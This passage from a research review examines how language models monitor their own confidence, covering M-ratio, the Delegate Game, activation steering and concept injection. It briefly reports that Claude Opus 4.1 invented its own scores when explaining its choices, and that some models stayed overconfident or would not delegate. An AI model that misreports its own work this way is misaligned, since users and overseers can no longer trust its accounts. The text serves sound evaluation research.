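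An ideal observer uses all of this evidence to rate its confidence. If it has no bias towards either answer and rates its confidence on a continuous scale, the area under the curve is about 0.66 when d′ is 1 and about 0.90 when d′ is 3. Self-monitoring is perfect in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from skill at the task.

To correct for skill, psychologists use meta-d′, which is the d′ an ideal observer would need in order to produce the confidence ratings that the participant actually gave. They find it by fitting the signal detection model to the number of right and wrong answers at each rating. Dividing by the real d′ gives a measure of metacognitive efficiency:

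M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′.

If d′ is 2 and meta-d′ is 1.5, the M-ratio is 0.75, and the confidence ratings have lost some of the information behind the answers. A ratio of 1 means they have lost none. The ratio can exceed 1 if the participant gathers more evidence between answering and rating its confidence.

### The case for meta-d′

Servajean and Servajean tested three models on three tasks with two possible answers each. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether it was missing a "the". They gave each answer a confidence score from 1 to 5. The sentiment task had 20,000 sentences and the other two had 10,000 each.

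| Task | Model | d′ | meta-d′ | M-ratio | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Sentiment | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Sentiment | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Speech or writing | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Speech or writing | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
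| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Missing "the" | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Missing "the" | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

Every M-ratio was below 1, so all three models had room to improve. GPT-5's area under the curve was much higher on sentiment (0.87) than on speech and writing (0.73), but its M-ratio hardly changed. This suggests that its self-monitoring was equally efficient on both tasks and that the second task was harder.

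The two measures can give opposite rankings. DeepSeek on sentiment scored higher than Mistral on speech and writing by area under the curve (0.80 to 0.67), but lower by M-ratio (0.69 to 0.77). DeepSeek's task was easier (d′ of 3.24 against 2.30), which raised its area under the curve. The two measures gave similar results when models were compared on the same task, so M-ratio's correction for difficulty matters most when difficulty varies.

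Across the nine combinations of model and task, the rank correlation between the area and d′ was 0.9. The same correlation for M-ratio, calculated from the published figures, is 0.45. The area rises with skill, as a proxy should, but adds little information beyond the accuracy score. M-ratio adds more, but there is less reason to expect it to rise with general capability.

### Whether M-ratio is independent of performance

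The correlation of 0.45 comes from only nine results and is compatible with no relationship. However, Servajean and Servajean acknowledge that several recent studies of people challenge the long-held view that M-ratio is independent of task performance and of a general tendency towards high or low confidence. They also cite Rahnev, who compared a range of measures on these points in 2025 and concluded that M-ratio was still a good default.

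Dividing by d′ also makes the M-ratio unstable when d′ is small. In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, Cacioli (2026) gave the same 3,000 trivia questions to one small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in two number formats. Quantisation means storing a model's internal numbers with less precision to save memory. The M-ratio for arts and literature was the lowest of four subjects in the compressed format, at 0.61, and the highest in the more precise one, at 1.54. The d′ for that subject fell from 0.89 to 0.56. That drop alone would have raised the ratio by about 60%, and meta-d′ also rose by about 60%.

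Ranked by area under the curve, the four subjects fell in the same order in both formats, with arts first and science last. Cacioli reports a rank correlation between formats of 1.00 for the area and 0.00 for M-ratio, but the published M-ratios give −0.2. Two random rankings of four subjects have a 1 in 24 chance of matching exactly, so the correlation of 1.00 is only modest evidence of stability.

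Changing the questions moved the M-ratio about as much as changing the number format did, so the format may not be the main cause. Science had the lowest M-ratio of the four subjects, 0.79, in an earlier set of 5,000 questions and the highest, 1.35, in the new set, although the model answered both sets in the compressed format. Several of the d′ values were below 0.5, where M-ratio is known to be unreliable. The ratio is steadier when d′ is higher, but estimating it still takes a lot of data. Servajean and Servajean's estimate for Mistral, based on 10,000 sentences with a d′ of 1.24, had a 95% interval from 0.58 to 0.81.

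A more basic objection to the trivia results is that M-ratio should not have been used on those questions. Cacioli later reached this conclusion about a larger study that used the same method.

### Open-ended questions and a finding that shrank

When a model has to judge whether a "the" is missing from a sentence, it has two possible answers, and the experimenter can calculate a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. The experimenter can't calculate these rates for a question such as "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?", because the model can give thousands of different answers and there is no counterpart to the intact sentence. An alternative is to treat "right" and "wrong" as the two kinds of stimulus and the model's confidence as its response to them. But d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table of confidence against correctness, so their ratio is bound to be close to 1. Cacioli found that the remaining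 differences between models reflected whether confidence varied more among right answers or among wrong ones, not metacognitive efficiency.

Servajean and Servajean recommend meta-d′ wherever it applies, but accept that some of its assumptions may fail on open-ended questions. This narrows the disagreement, which still matters in practice because people mostly ask language models open-ended questions.

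Cacioli's replacement comes from information theory:

meta-I₂ᵣ = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct).

H(correct) is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before anyone sees the confidence, and I(correct; confidence) is how much seeing the confidence reduces that uncertainty. The invented Model A would score 0, since its confidence never changes, and Model B would score 1. The measure works with any number of possible answers. Small samples inflate it because some confidence levels will match right answers by luck. To correct for this, Cacioli shuffled the confidences 2,000 times to estimate how much information luck alone would produce, then subtracted that amount.

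The study tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model): Mistral-7B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, and the Base and Instruct versions of Llama-3-8B. Each model answered 5,000 questions from the trivia set TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions at seven settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. This produced 224,000 answers in total.

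The first version of the paper, from March 2026, used M-ratio. The second version, from July, used the new measure, which reversed the order of the models. Mistral, with the lowest accuracy on TriviaQA (43%), now had the most informative confidence (0.328), and Gemma-2, with the highest accuracy (60%), had the least informative (0.143). The rank correlation between accuracy and metacognitive information was −1.00, so more capable models seemed worse at recognizing their own mistakes. This would have counted against the idea that metacognition rises with general capability.

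Cacioli was already cautious about this result. A weak model makes many obvious mistakes and has low confidence in them, while a strong model's mistakes are mostly near misses, on which high confidence is reasonable. The strong model's confidence would then be less informative even if it monitored itself equally well. Meta-I₂ᵣ corrects for how many mistakes a model makes but not for how hard they are to spot.

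A third version traced much of the effect to the scoring. The marking program compared each answer with a list of accepted ones and required a close match, so it often rejected right answers inside longer sentences. Mistral, the wordiest model, was affected most. Corrected marking cut its metacognitive information from 0.308 to 0.192 in history and from 0.286 to 0.148 in science, while the figures for Llama-3-Base changed little. Mistral's long answers may also have had distinctive token probabilities, in which case its confidence had partly been predicting the marking program's errors.

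After the correction, the rank correlation between accuracy and metacognitive information was −0.80 on TriviaQA and 0.00 on Natural Questions. With four models, swapping two neighbours in a perfectly inverse ranking changes the correlation from −1.00 to −0.80, so the TriviaQA figure alone would not have overturned the claim of an inverse relationship. The Natural Questions result was stronger evidence against the claim, and Cacioli withdrew it. The corrected program still rejects some correct answers. When people checked a further sample of answers it had rejected, 18.4% were correct, and the rate varied by a factor of 2.4 between models.

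Some results held up. The most informative model's confidence carried about twice as much information as the least informative model's, and Gemma-2 came last on both sets of questions. Raising the temperature lowered the accuracy of all four models, but metacognitive information barely changed in three of them. This is better evidence that accuracy and metacognitive information are distinct than a comparison between models would be, because only the temperature changes. In Llama-3-Base, however, confidence became clearly more informative as accuracy fell.

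Cacioli also measured how much the information helped a user who accepts only the half of the answers with the highest confidence. Accuracy on the accepted half rose from 47.8% to 74.0% for Llama-3-Base, from 58.4% to 82.8% for Llama-3-Instruct and from 62.7% to 80.1% for Gemma-2. The models ranked in the same order by gain as by metacognitive information, but a less accurate model also has more room to gain. With perfect information, Llama-3-Base could have gained 47.8 points and Gemma-2 only 37.3. As a share of the possible gain, Llama-3-Instruct moves ahead of Llama-3-Base, with 59% against about 55%, and Gemma-2 remains last with 47%.

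### Model size and longer reasoning

Liu and colleagues find that studies of self-assessment generally report better results for larger models, whichever measure they use. If this held up, metacognition scores would rise with general capability, which is one of the conditions for a proxy. They warn that the evidence comes from a small number of models, either below 9 billion parameters or large models whose makers keep the size secret. The tasks also differ between studies. Where a study did not correct for skill at the task, a larger model would score higher because it performed the task better, even if its self-monitoring were no more efficient.

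Longer reasoning complicates the pattern. Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Liu and colleagues report that Sha and colleagues found that long chains of steps improved performance but made it harder for the models to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. In some model families, the smallest reasoning model had the best metacognitive sensitivity. Sha and colleagues suggest that a longer chain leaves the model with more to evaluate. However, all their tasks involved manipulating digits. Another possible explanation is that reasoning removes the easy mistakes and leaves near misses, which are harder to detect.

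Other studies in the survey found neither a trade-off nor a benefit. Barkan and colleagues asked leading models to predict whether they would succeed at a task. The predictions were better than chance, but reasoning models predicted no better than others, and familiarity with the task did not help. Hwang and colleagues found that models with better reasoning ability were not better at estimating how hard a reading exercise was. Marjanović and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, could not keep track of the length of its own chain of reasoning.

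*Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Meta-Cognition, but Need a Good Lens* (Ma, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared signals inside small models with the scores that a separate judging model gave to each step of a mathematical solution. In Qwen2.5-7B, the model used to examine the effect of difficulty, signals and scores agreed clearly on grade-school problems, but the correlation fell sharply as the problems got harder. Self-monitoring was therefore weakest where mistakes were most likely, although the judging model may also be less reliable on hard problems, which would weaken the correlation even if Qwen's own signals were sound.

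All of these results predate GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5, the strongest model in Servajean and Servajean's experiments, used a medium level of reasoning. Its M-ratios of 0.83 to 0.87 show that a reasoning model can monitor itself fairly efficiently on short classification tasks, but not whether it can do so over a long chain of steps.

### What post-training changes

Liu and colleagues cite research that partly attributes overconfidence to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Prasad and Nguyen showed overconfidence without needing an answer key by having two models argue opposite sides of a debate and estimate their own chances of winning. Only one can win, so their estimates should add up to 100%, but both models reported high confidence and became more certain as the debate went on. Cash and colleagues found that models, unlike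 people, struggled to adjust their confidence afterward to reflect how well they had done.

These are mostly failures of calibration, and the invented Model B shows that calibration can be poor while sensitivity is perfect. Evidence about sensitivity is scarcer. Liu and colleagues cite the first version of Cacioli's paper for the claim that post-training reduces metacognitive efficiency, especially in science. That version relied on the abandoned M-ratio, but the corrected figures give the claim some support. In science, metacognitive information was 0.256 for Llama-3-Base and 0.140 for Llama-3-Instruct, the same model after post-training. The Instruct version also scored lower in history, geography and the arts, by smaller amounts, but it scored slightly higher in popular culture, and in sport the figure rose from 0.269 to 0.350. One pair of models can't establish a general rule, but these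 results suggest that post-training can reduce self-monitoring in some subjects while improving it in others.

Distillation trains one model on the reasoning that another has written out. According to Liu and colleagues, Sha and colleagues found that distilling large models' reasoning into smaller ones impaired metacognitive sensitivity. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026), a study of medical questions, shows that the usual measures can miss harm from distillation. Accuracy, calibration error and the Brier score all improved, but the individual reasoning steps contained more factual errors.

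After distillation, a step with a hedge such as "probably" was still 23.1 percentage points more likely to be wrong than a step without one, compared with 24.6 points before. But the model hedged about as often as before while making more errors in its reasoning. A doctor could therefore still use the hedges to find the weaker steps within an answer, but she could not tell from how cautious the reasoning sounded overall that it had become less reliable. She would not notice this from the final answers either, because more of them were right.

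### Transfer between subjects

A single metacognition score, such as the one in Google DeepMind's proposed profile, is useful only if self-monitoring carries over from one subject to another. Cacioli's corrected figures suggest that it only partly does. Science was the weakest of six subjects for all four models, and popular culture was the strongest for three of them. Gemma-2's metacognitive information ranged from 0.079 in science to 0.275 in popular culture, so a user who learned to trust its confidence on films would be misled on physics. Llama-3-Base varied much less, from 0.256 to 0.331.

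GPT-5's M-ratio, however, stayed steady across Servajean and Servajean's three tasks, which suggests that self-monitoring can carry over from one task to another, though all three tasks involved classifying single sentences. Mistral's M-ratio on the same tasks ranged from 0.69 to 0.90, so how far self-monitoring carries over may depend on the model. Liu and colleagues knew of no research on whether a language model has one mechanism for judging itself or a separate one for each subject.

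A more direct test is to train a model to judge itself better on one subject and see whether it also improves on others. If it does, it has probably learned something general. Liu and colleagues describe promising results from training, but those results address related questions rather than this one. Park and colleagues trained models to report more accurately what they knew. When other researchers rewarded models for metacognitive accuracy during training, the models' expressed uncertainty came to match their internal uncertainty more closely. This makes a model's reports more faithful but does not guarantee accuracy, since a model can be internally 95% sure of a false answer and faithfully report 95%.

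Cacioli's study of number formats also tested transfer, with hypotheses registered in advance. Science had looked like the weakest of four subjects for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so one copy of the model was trained on 651 science examples designed to raise its confidence in right answers. Other copies were trained on the same number of examples from geography or from all four subjects. Each copy then answered 3,000 new questions across all four.

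None of the predicted improvements appeared. The science training doubled the gap between the model's average confidence in right and wrong science answers, from 0.076 to 0.152, but meta-d′ in science fell from 0.66 to 0.54, a change well within the range of chance. The gap can widen without making mistakes easier to find if the model becomes even surer of answers it was already sure of, while right and wrong answers remain as mixed as before among the doubtful ones.

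The change in confidence did spread to other subjects. Training on science widened the gap in all three of the others, including geography, where it rose from 0.106 to 0.156. Training on geography widened the gap from 0.076 to 0.133 in science, but only from 0.106 to 0.115 in geography itself. The model seems to have learned a general habit of confidence, and there is no sign that it got better at judging particular answers.

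However, this is weak evidence against transfer. Cacioli chose science using M-ratios from the compressed format but had to test the trained models in the precise format, where science no longer looked weak. The measurements were also too rough to detect a moderate effect, since the 95% interval for the difference in science meta-d′ between the copy trained on science and the copy trained on all four subjects ran from −0.46 to 0.42, while meta-d′ itself was only about 0.6.

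## Tests in which a model must act on what it knows about itself

Token probabilities can distinguish a model's right answers from its wrong ones even when they don't affect what the model does next. To test whether a model can use this information, researchers give it a decision it can make better if it knows its own limits, such as whether to answer a question or leave it to someone else. They score the decision and ignore what the model writes about its certainty.

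### From animal trials to language models

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, argues that language models are unusually poor sources of self-reports. They learn from a sizeable share of all human writing, much of it introspective, and their training favours plausible, pleasing replies. A model can therefore adapt its training text into a convincing expression of doubt, such as "I have a feeling I've got this wrong", whether or not anything inside the model corresponds to those words.

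Animals can't report their doubts, so psychologists devised tests that need no language. In one kind, the animal does a memory or perception task of varying difficulty and may decline a trial. If it mostly declines the trials it would have failed, it may be monitoring its own uncertainty. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) describes a version with rodents. The animal smells a mixture of two odours and goes left or right depending on which is stronger. It then either waits for a delayed reward or leaves to start a new trial. Waiting is worthwhile only if the choice was probably right, so leaving early suggests low confidence.

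A weakness of such tests is that a subject can sometimes recognize hard trials by their surface features. A rat might learn that nearly even mixtures seldom lead to a reward and leave whenever it smells such a mixture, without monitoring anything about itself. A language model could likewise decline long questions full of formulas because people tend to find them difficult.

### The Delegate Game

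In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model decides whether to answer each question itself or pass it to a teammate, aiming to get as many right answers as possible between them. Ackerman first gives the model a baseline test to find out which questions it gets right. The game then opens with a record of 50 other questions, which the model can use to judge how good the teammate is. The record shows whether the teammate got each question right, along with the model's own answers, which usually aren't marked right or wrong.

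Suppose the model would get 50 of 100 questions right and the teammate has a 60% chance of getting each question right. If the model has no idea which questions it would get right, it should delegate them all, for an expected score of 60. A model with perfect self-knowledge would answer the 50 it gets right and delegate the other 50, of which the teammate would get 30 right on average, for an expected score of 80.

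Ackerman used 447 science questions from the GPQA benchmark and 500 factual questions from SimpleQA, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. Ackerman controlled for surface signs of difficulty, including each question's subject, length and share of non-alphabetic characters, and human difficulty ratings for the science questions. For some models, the controls also included the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. Ackerman then calculated a partial correlation, which is the correlation between delegating and being wrong that remains after accounting for these cues.

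Across 17 models and the four question sets, the partial correlation never exceeded 0.3. A partial correlation of 0.3 means that correctness accounts for about 9% of the variation in decisions that the surface cues don't explain. Many models had correlations reliably above zero on some question sets, but few did on all four. Newer and more capable models tended to do better, and this trend was clear on three of the sets.

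Correctness is a harsh standard, because a model may make full use of a confidence signal that is itself a poor guide to the truth. Where token probabilities were available, Ackerman therefore also compared decisions with the entropy of the model's baseline answer:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of option i. Four equally likely options give 2 bits, while probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give about 0.24. The partial correlation between entropy and delegation reached nearly 0.5 in the best model, so some models did tend to delegate the questions on which their answers had been spread out.

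A correlation with entropy could arise without any self-monitoring. If the model chooses between the answers and "delegate" in a single step, a strongly favoured answer leaves less probability for delegating. Ackerman checked this by having a few of the successful models first decide whether to answer or delegate, and showing them the question again only if they chose to answer. The effect shrank but generally remained.

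Surface cues still mattered, often as much as the internal signal or more. Nearly 30% of the cues that reliably predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. For example, several models were more likely to delegate factual questions with numerical answers, although they did better than average on them. Even so, delegation usually followed surface cues less closely, and entropy more closely, than the same models' stated confidence ratings did. This supports testing models by their actions rather than their self-reports.

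### A reluctance to delegate

If a model answers every question itself, its delegation can't correlate with its correctness, however well it knows its limits. Nearly all the models delegated more often to a stronger teammate, so they understood that part of the game. But some were reluctant to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record. OpenAI's models showed a significant bias towards answering rather than delegating in 15 of 16 comparisons. GPT-5 had the strongest bias, which Ackerman thinks may explain its weak result.

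A model's reluctance to delegate probably comes from training on human feedback, which can instil a habit of attempting every question. The game is supposed to measure a capability, but this propensity also affects the result. An experimenter could partly separate the two by raising the penalty for wrong answers until even a reluctant model delegated some questions, then checking which ones it delegated first.

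Claude Opus 4.1 also did poorly, and its explanations fit the case against self-reports. When the prompt allowed it to explain itself, it sometimes made up its score on the opening questions. It delegated in one reply after claiming 11 right answers out of 50, and answered in others after claiming 32.

Bets can also be hard to interpret. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had 54 open models classify strings by their grammar and place a low or high bet on each decision. Thirty-seven of the models always placed the same bet, even though some of them classified accurately. These models may have been unable to tell their good decisions from their bad ones. But if a high bet pays on average whenever a decision is more likely right than wrong, a model that is better than chance on every string should always bet high.

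Few models used self-knowledge to improve their team's result. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5's team scored higher than both the model and its teammate, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. In most other cases, the team would have done substantially better by leaving every question to its stronger member.

### The Second Chance Game

Ackerman's other game tests whether a model can anticipate what it would say. The model sees a question from the baseline test, with its earlier answer hidden. It is told, truthfully or not, that the answer was wrong and that it should give a different one. To comply reliably, the model has to work out what it would have answered and avoid that.

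Models also change their answers when the wording around a question changes, so Ackerman ran a neutral version in which the prompt said that the earlier response had been lost in transmission. The score is

lift = (c − n) / (1 − n),

where c is the share of answers that change in the game and n is the share that change in the neutral version. If a model changes 20% of its answers under the neutral prompt and 50% in the game, its lift is 0.375. Perfect self-prediction would give 1. The best models reached only about half of that.

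A model could also raise its score by choosing at random, picking an option it considered implausible or adding noise to its choice. Random choice would give chance-level accuracy on questions the model had got wrong before, but nearly all the models did better than that. A model picking implausible options would rarely pick its second choice from the baseline test, yet most models picked that option most often. Noise would spread out the answer probabilities, and they did spread out in several models. Of the 12 models Ackerman could check this way, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had results on both multiple-choice sets that none of these strategies explained.

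The score may also partly measure deference to the prompt. A model that could predict its own answers should find the confident ones easiest to avoid, but every model was more likely to change an answer it had been unsure of. However, a model that is certain of its answer also has good reason to doubt the prompt's claim that the answer was wrong. A milder prompt, which did not demand a "different" answer, lowered the rate of change, although the pattern across models stayed much the same.

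OpenAI's models did best here, though GPT-5 did poorly in the Delegate Game. Ackerman concludes that anticipating one's output is a separate skill from judging one's confidence, and a rarer one. If so, a single game can't measure metacognition as a whole. Another possibility is that the games differ mainly in which trained habits lower a model's score. The newest models in the study date from August 2025, so the study can't show whether the upward trend has continued.

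### Changing a model's confidence

Delegation may correlate with confidence because both depend on something else, such as the topic. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested for a causal link. They gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded how confident the models were. Then they repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

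GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence in the first round predicted these decisions far better than the question's difficulty, its wording or how easily relevant text could be found on Wikipedia. When its confidence was about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain.

Abstaining raised GPT-4o's accuracy only slightly, from 63.7% when it had to answer every question to 69.1% on the questions it chose to answer. Abstaining at random would have left its accuracy at about 63.7%, while knowing exactly which questions it would get wrong would have let it answer the same number without an error.

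For the causal test, Kumaran and colleagues used Gemma 3 27B, an open model whose activations (the numbers passed between its layers) they could change. They took 25 questions on which Gemma had strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was weak. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly. Subtracting the average activations for the second group from those for the first gave a direction v, which they added to the activations r at a chosen layer while Gemma worked on 500 new questions:

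r′ = r + αv.

A positive α should make the model more confident and a negative α less so. Without any change, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions. The strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, with 59.2% accuracy on the questions it answered. The strongest push towards high confidence cut abstention to 7.0%, with 53.7% accuracy on the questions it answered.

The intervention clearly changed behaviour, but it is less certain what it changed inside the model. Because the researchers chose the questions by comparing answers with abstention, the direction may partly represent abstaining. They attribute 67.1% of the effect to a shift of probability from abstention to the real answers. But Gemma abstains when abstention is the most probable option, so this shift is nearly the same thing as the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

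Kumaran's later solo study partly addresses this objection. He extracted a direction related to stated confidence from Gemma 4's activations, recorded before the model had seen any request to abstain. Steering along that direction still changed the model's later decisions.

Kumaran and colleagues also told models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a threshold T. Abstention rose with the threshold, but GPT-4o was far more cautious than its instructions. At confidence C, it was equally likely to answer or abstain when the threshold was roughly

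T = 1.80C − 97.6,

with both in per cent. At 80% confidence this gives a threshold of about 46%, whereas a model following the instruction exactly would have the two equal. Gemma 3 almost never abstained under the original wording until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 rewordings and kept the one that worked best. With only the first prompt, they might have concluded that Gemma couldn't follow a threshold at all.

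### Commitment and correctness

A model can act on its confidence even if that confidence says little about whether it is right. In his later study, Kumaran asked eight models to answer questions and state their confidence. Only afterwards did each model decide whether to show its answer to a user or say "I don't know". For each measure of confidence, he calculated

gap = area for the decision − area for correctness,

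where each area is an area under the ROC curve. Stated confidence predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness, with an average gap of 0.16. For token probabilities the average gap was close to zero. The pattern held in 15 of 16 combinations of reasoning model and question set, including those with Gemini Flash 3 and Kimi K2 Think.

Even if stated confidence were purely an estimate of correctness, it would predict the model's decision better than it predicted correctness. If a model shows every answer above 70% confidence and withholds the rest, its confidence predicts the decision perfectly but correctness only imperfectly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. In the four models that answered without extended reasoning, the remainder still predicted the decision (median area 0.64) but predicted correctness no better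 than chance (0.49).

He concludes that stated confidence mainly expresses how ready a model is to stand by an answer. If so, agreement between a model's stated confidence and its actions is evidence of consistency, but much weaker evidence that the model knows when it is wrong. The decisions did contain some information about errors, since all the reasoning models withheld wrong answers more often than right ones on every question set, by 5 to 26 percentage points.

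### Questions that nobody can answer

Declining is also the right response to a question that has no answer. MetaMedQA, a medical benchmark from Griot and colleagues (2025), tests whether models recognise such questions. Their paper is titled *Large language models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*, but Ackerman cites it as evidence for a milder claim, that models can sometimes report a lack of knowledge.

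Liu and colleagues give three reasons why a clinical system may need to say "I don't know": the evidence conflicts, key information about the patient is missing, or the question lies outside the system's scope. The first two are facts about the case, which take medical skill to notice, and only the third is a fact about the system. A model could spot every case with a missing blood test and still not recognise that it knows very little about tropical diseases.

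A test of unanswerable medical questions rewards medical knowledge as well as any metacognition. It also rewards a habit of declining, unless it includes answerable questions and counts declining them as a mistake. Questions that other models can answer but the tested model can't are better for isolating self-knowledge, because the model can't rely on spotting a flaw in the question. Kumaran and colleagues came closer to this by using factual questions that all had answers, though their prompt warned that some might not.

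### Finding and repairing errors

Researchers often say a model shows metacognition when it reviews and revises its output, but Liu and colleagues find this use only loosely related to the word's meaning in psychology. SeaWolf-AI's *FINAL Bench Released* presents a self-published benchmark of this kind, with 100 tasks in 15 subject areas. The benchmark separately scores whether a model says it might be wrong and whether it corrects its errors. Nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.694 for expressing doubt and 0.302 for correcting errors.

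SeaWolf-AI takes this to mean that the models sound humble but can't act on their doubts, and that self-correction is the real bottleneck to AGI, but the scores don't establish either claim. A model can voice doubt with a stock phrase, but to repair an error it has to solve the problem. A student who rightly suspects a mistake in her proof may not know the theorem she needs to fix it, and more self-knowledge wouldn't help her. To reduce this confound, testers could count only the problems that a model solves on a fresh attempt.

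SeaWolf-AI also reports that metacognition helps more on harder tasks, with a correlation of −0.777. If this is the correlation between starting scores and gains, part of it arises because a model that already scores 0.9 on a task can gain at most 0.1.

In *Think2*, Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma (2026) tried to improve self-correction with a prompt that makes a model plan, monitor its work and evaluate the result. They tested it on two small models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, and report a threefold increase in successful self-correction. Qwen repaired 12 of 24 errors with the new prompt, compared with 7 of 43 with three simpler prompts combined.

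The comparison overstates the new prompt's advantage. Of the 43 errors made with the simpler prompts, 20 came from a standard prompt that asked for an answer without intermediate steps, which leaves little room for visible correction. Only one of those 20 was repaired. Excluding them, the repair rate was 6 out of 23 with the simpler prompts and 12 out of 24 with the new one, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance.

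Excluding ties, human raters judged the new prompt's reasoning more trustworthy in 84.1% of comparisons. They didn't know which prompt had produced which text, but a prompt that asks for monitoring and evaluation will tend to produce text that looks self-aware. Such ratings have the same problem that led Ackerman to avoid self-reports.

The accuracy results were less favorable. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the prompt lowered Llama's score from 80.7% to 69.6%. On CorrectBench, which requires a model to find and correct errors, it raised Llama's score from 52.9% to 68.1%, but asking for step-by-step reasoning raised it to 75.0%. Most of the gain over the standard prompt may therefore come from giving the model more room to reason.

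Elenjical and colleagues also had each model decide whether a question needed the full procedure or a quick answer. Llama's score on CorrectBench then fell from 68.1% to 57.3%. They suspect that it mistook short but difficult questions for easy ones, which would be another case of surface signs of difficulty misleading a model. But they had told the model to judge how demanding the question was, not its own chance of answering correctly, so even a perfect score would not have required self-knowledge.

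## Experiments that change a model's internal states and ask it to report them

In the Delegate Game, an experimenter has to infer from a model's choices whether it has any information about its own state. A more direct test is to change that state and ask the model whether anything is different. A correct answer may be a sign of introspection, meaning a report that depends on the internal state it describes and that the model could not have produced from the input alone.

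### Injecting a concept

A language model processes text in layers. For each token, each layer takes in a list of thousands of numbers, adjusts them and passes them on. These numbers are the model's activations, and a researcher with access to the model can read or edit them while it runs. Many concepts correspond to directions in the space of possible activations, so text about bread tends to shift the activations in a particular direction.

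*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first published by Anthropic in 2025) used this property to plant concepts in Claude models. To find the pattern for a word such as "bread", Lindsey asked a model to talk about it, recorded the activations just before the reply, and subtracted the average activations for the same request about other words. He then multiplied the resulting vector by a chosen strength and added it to the activations at one layer. Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma's confidence in the same way, but they did not ask the model about it.

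Suppose a model's activations were three numbers instead of thousands. If the request about bread gives (3, 1, 4) and those about other words average (1, 1, 2), the vector for bread is the difference, (2, 0, 2). Adding it at strength 2 means adding (4, 0, 4), which turns activations of (0, 5, 1) into (4, 5, 5).

Lindsey told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its activations, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. The model succeeded only if it answered coherently, said it had detected a thought before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. The order matters because injecting a vector for "bread", for example, also makes the model more likely to write about bread. A model that has just written "bread" for no reason could infer from its own text that something is wrong.

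### What the Claude models detected

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 control trials with no injection, none of the publicly released Claude models claimed to detect one. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%, but that is far below 20%. The 20% may be slightly inflated, because it is the best result from the many layers and strengths Lindsey tried.

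The model detected injected concepts best when they were added about two-thirds of the way through its layers. It usually failed to report weak injections, and strong ones made the concept dominate the reply. After a strong injection of "dust", for example, the model described seeing a speck of dust. At moderate strengths, it sometimes denied detecting anything even though the concept clearly influenced its reply, as when it added that the ocean remained calm. Abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal" were the easiest to detect. Random vectors had to be much stronger to have any effect, and even then the model reported only 9 out of 100.

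To check whether injections made the model more inclined to say yes in general, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which it normally answered no, and found no increase in yes answers. He also tested whether the model claimed detections in order to talk about the injected concept, by telling it that it could discuss any concept it chose if it detected nothing. It still detected 18% of injections in 50 trials.

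However, results depended heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining injection, yes answers rose from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 replies suggested introspection. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the most capable models in the study, did best, but success did not closely follow capability among the others. All the models tested predate Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the study can't show whether newer models are more reliable.

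In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into the model's side of a conversation and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called it an accident. If he had injected the matching concept into the activations from before the word, the model was more likely to claim the word as its own, sometimes with an invented reason. Injecting the concept after the word had no similar effect. The text was the same either way, so the model's answer must have depended partly on its earlier activations. The effect was strongest when the concept was injected at a layer just past the halfway point, which suggests that it relies on a different mechanism from the detection of injected thoughts.

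### How an open model detects an injection

Lindsey's experiments did not identify the mechanism. Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, looked for it in open models in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). When they injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62 in their main model, Gemma 3 27B, it detected about 39% of the injections, with no false alarms.

The ability came from post-training. At lower strengths, the researchers compared three versions of Gemma: the base model that has only learned to predict text, the ordinary released model, and a copy from which they had removed the direction in activation space that drives refusals.

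| Version of Gemma 3 27B | Strength | Claimed detection with an injection | Claimed detection without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | up to 4 | 39.5–41.7% | 42.3% |
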